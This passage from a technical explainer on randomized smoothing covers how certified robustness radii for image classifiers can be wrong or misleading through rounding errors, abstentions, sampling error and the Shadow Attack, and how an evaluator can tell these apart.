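Calculating the table of probabilities takes another four to six minutes, but only once. Inputs that are not whole levels need an extra step. The evaluator can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. With a grid spacing of 1/1000, this costs a CIFAR-10 image at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, twice what its formula yields.)

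On the one-dimensional example, the sound procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance to the adversarial example. Running both procedures on the same network and comparing the radii would therefore have revealed the failure. A gradient attack would probably have missed it, because the equality test in the base classifier has no useful gradient. An evaluator can also compare the vote share at a perturbed input with the minimum the theorem allows. This can expose a false certificate even if the label has not changed.

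A different rounding error can occur when the computer calculates the radius. If the computed radius is slightly too large, an adversarial example can fit inside it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed this by attacking linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. One handwritten digit had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925 and an adversarial example at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

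On linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images when ordinary software computed the perturbation's norm. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the norm instead, the highest rate was 0.16%. Most of the successes therefore depended on rounding in the norm as well as in the radius.

Their remedy is to use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, and to report the lower limit as the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. But applying interval arithmetic to the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) would not fix Voráček and Hein's counterexample, because the error there occurs earlier, when the computer adds the noise.

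### Abstentions inside the certified radius

A certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, but users get answers from PREDICT, which uses only a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this difference with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius R. If the correct class keeps just over half of the votes, g's answer stays the same, but PREDICT often abstains.

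Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images at r = 0.5, with two classes and σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier gets 500 right. Each of these 500 images has a flat decision boundary, which is 0.55 away for 300 of them and 1.5 away for the other 200. With 100,000 votes, CERTIFY certifies all 500 at r = 0.5, so certified accuracy is 50%.

The attack moves each image a distance of 0.5 straight towards its boundary. The correct class then has 54% of the votes for the 300 images and 98% for the 200. The table shows the average results of running PREDICT on the attacked images with α = 0.001.

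| Votes in PREDICT | Correct answers | Abstentions among the 500 | Accuracy if abstentions count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 202 | 298 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 263 | 237 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 50% |

With 100 votes, the measured accuracy is 30 points below certified accuracy, although the attack did not change any of g's predictions. This gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because an abstention is not a counterexample. Rerunning PREDICT on the attacked images with more votes, and counting abstentions separately from wrong labels, would show that the gap comes from abstentions.

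An operator who needs an answer, and not merely the absence of a wrong one, can use a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the distance within which the correct class leads by some margin. The half-space argument guarantees the correct class a vote share of at least q if

‖δ‖ < σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

This is the usual radius minus σΦ⁻¹(q). The table gives the share needed to keep PREDICT's abstention rate below 1%, again with two classes and α = 0.001.

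| Votes in PREDICT | Share the correct class needs | Reduction in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.73σ |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.22σ |
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.07σ |
| 100,000 | 51% | 0.02σ |

For an image with a certified radius of 0.57 at σ = 0.25, a service that uses 100 votes per answer could guarantee an answer only within a radius of about 0.39.

Abstention rates on clean images understate this problem. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, going from 100 to 10,000 votes nearly eliminated abstentions, but accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%. Most of the abstentions were on images that g would have got wrong. An attacker can cause abstentions on images that g gets right.

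Such an attack can do harm even though the certificate holds, because a system that abstains has to fall back on something else, such as a human reviewer or a simpler model. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who trigger the fallback to reduce the system's performance or make it unavailable. These attackers tamper with the model's training, but a perturbation of the input can trigger the same fallback.

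Counting abstentions in the defender's favour can be just as misleading. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing to limit what a model's outputs reveal. It counts abstentions when reporting certified radii, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. But when it tests attacks meant to extract private information or copy the model, it makes the classifier always return a label, so that no attack fails only because the classifier abstained.

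### What a failure probability of 0.001 means

CERTIFY fails when its lower confidence bound is higher than the true pA. At α = 0.001, this happens on average for at most ten of 10,000 images. If failures are independent and occur at this maximum rate, at least one is almost certain, and the chance of more than 20 is less than 0.2%.

A lower bound on pA that is too high doesn't always make the certified radius too large, because the true robust radius can exceed the radius computed from the exact pA. For the slab with half-width σ, the correct class gets 68% of the votes and the true radius is 0.93σ. To certify a larger radius, CERTIFY would need a lower bound above 82%, which is practically impossible with 100,000 votes. So the number of false certificates could be well below ten.

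False certificates are also usually only slightly too large. If the boundary is flat, pA = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, the true radius is 0.21, and only about 1 in 50 false certificates from 100,000 votes exceeds it by more than about 0.001. A confirmed adversarial example at half the certified radius must therefore have another cause, such as a coding error or rounding.

Setting α to one in ten million for each image gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct at once. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify then falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. For an image with 99,000 correct votes at σ = 0.25, the radius of 0.57 shrinks by less than 0.01.

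Reusing noise, as in the faster version of the sound procedure, leaves each certificate valid but makes failures on different images dependent. The average number of failures is still at most ten in 10,000 images, but many may occur together. This average guarantees only that the probability of 100 or more failures is at most 10%. Cohen and colleagues' correction for certified accuracy over a whole test set assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply to reused noise.

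An attack can also appear to succeed inside the certified radius R because of sampling error in the test. Jin and colleagues attacked smoothed networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and reported success inside R on up to 21% of certified images at α = 0.001. They tried 1,000 slightly different perturbations per image and counted a success if any changed the majority vote.

| Noise level σ | Success rate with 100 votes | Success rate with 10,000 votes |
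|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They object that a simple majority can be wrong by chance and that trying many perturbations makes such an error likely. For example, if each vote has a 60% chance of going to the correct class, a majority of 100 votes is wrong about 1.7% of the time, so at least one error in 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain. With 10,000 votes, such an error would practically never occur.

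The table supports their objection. More votes tend to give larger certified radii, which should have made errors inside them easier to find, but the success rate fell at every noise level. Rounding errors would not disappear with more votes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability.

Before calling a certificate wrong, an evaluator should therefore fix the perturbation and repeat both measurements with fresh noise:

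1. Recalculate the perturbation's norm in the same units as the certificate.
2. Run PREDICT on the perturbed image with many more votes and a smaller α. If the original label wins, the apparent success was a sampling error.
3. Run CERTIFY on the original image again, also with more votes and a smaller α. If the new radius is smaller than the perturbation, the first certificate was probably one of the failures that α allows.

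If the wrong label still wins and the new radius still covers the perturbation, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

### Large radii for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that look almost unchanged but receive a wrong label with a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack has no L2 budget. For each wrong class ȳ, it searches for the perturbation δ that maximises

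−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

L is the average loss for the wrong class ȳ over 400 noisy copies, so lowering it makes the classifier assign more of the copies to ȳ and increases that class's certified radius. The other terms make the change hard to see. C penalises a large average change in any colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

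The attack took 300 gradient steps and found a wrong label for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version limited to grey perturbations succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the mean certified radii of the original and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
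| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average than the originals across models and noise levels, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because it tried only ten target classes to save computation. SmoothAdv training did not prevent the attack on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where the mean radius was 0.60 for original images and 0.65 for attacked ones.

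These certificates are all valid, since a certified radius never guarantees that the predicted label is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that they remain "technically correct". The attacked image lies outside the original image's certified ball, since two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If the radii are 0.47 and 0.65, the perturbation must have a norm of at least their sum, 1.12.

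A smoothed classifier can certify a wrong label even without an attack. With 10,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier confidently returned a wrong label for 30% of unmodified ImageNet images.

The attack is possible because the L2 norm is a poor measure of how visible a smooth change is. Raising every pixel value in an image by 5 out of 255 is hard to notice, but the change has an L2 norm of 1.09 for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.6 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise hides fine detail much better than such broad changes, so the classifier can still assign the noisy copies to the same wrong class.

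Requiring a minimum radius doesn't solve the problem. Judging by the means and spreads of the radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a minimum of 0.5 would reject about half of the original images and accept most of the attacked ones. The requirement forces an attacker to make larger changes, but smooth changes can be large in L2 norm and still hard to see.

PGD-L2 with a budget inside the certified radius could not have revealed this weakness. To find it, an evaluator has to run an attack that limits visible change instead of the L2 norm, apply CERTIFY to the results, and compare the labels with the correct ones. A larger L2 radius doesn't make the label correct, so protecting against such changes requires a defence designed for them.
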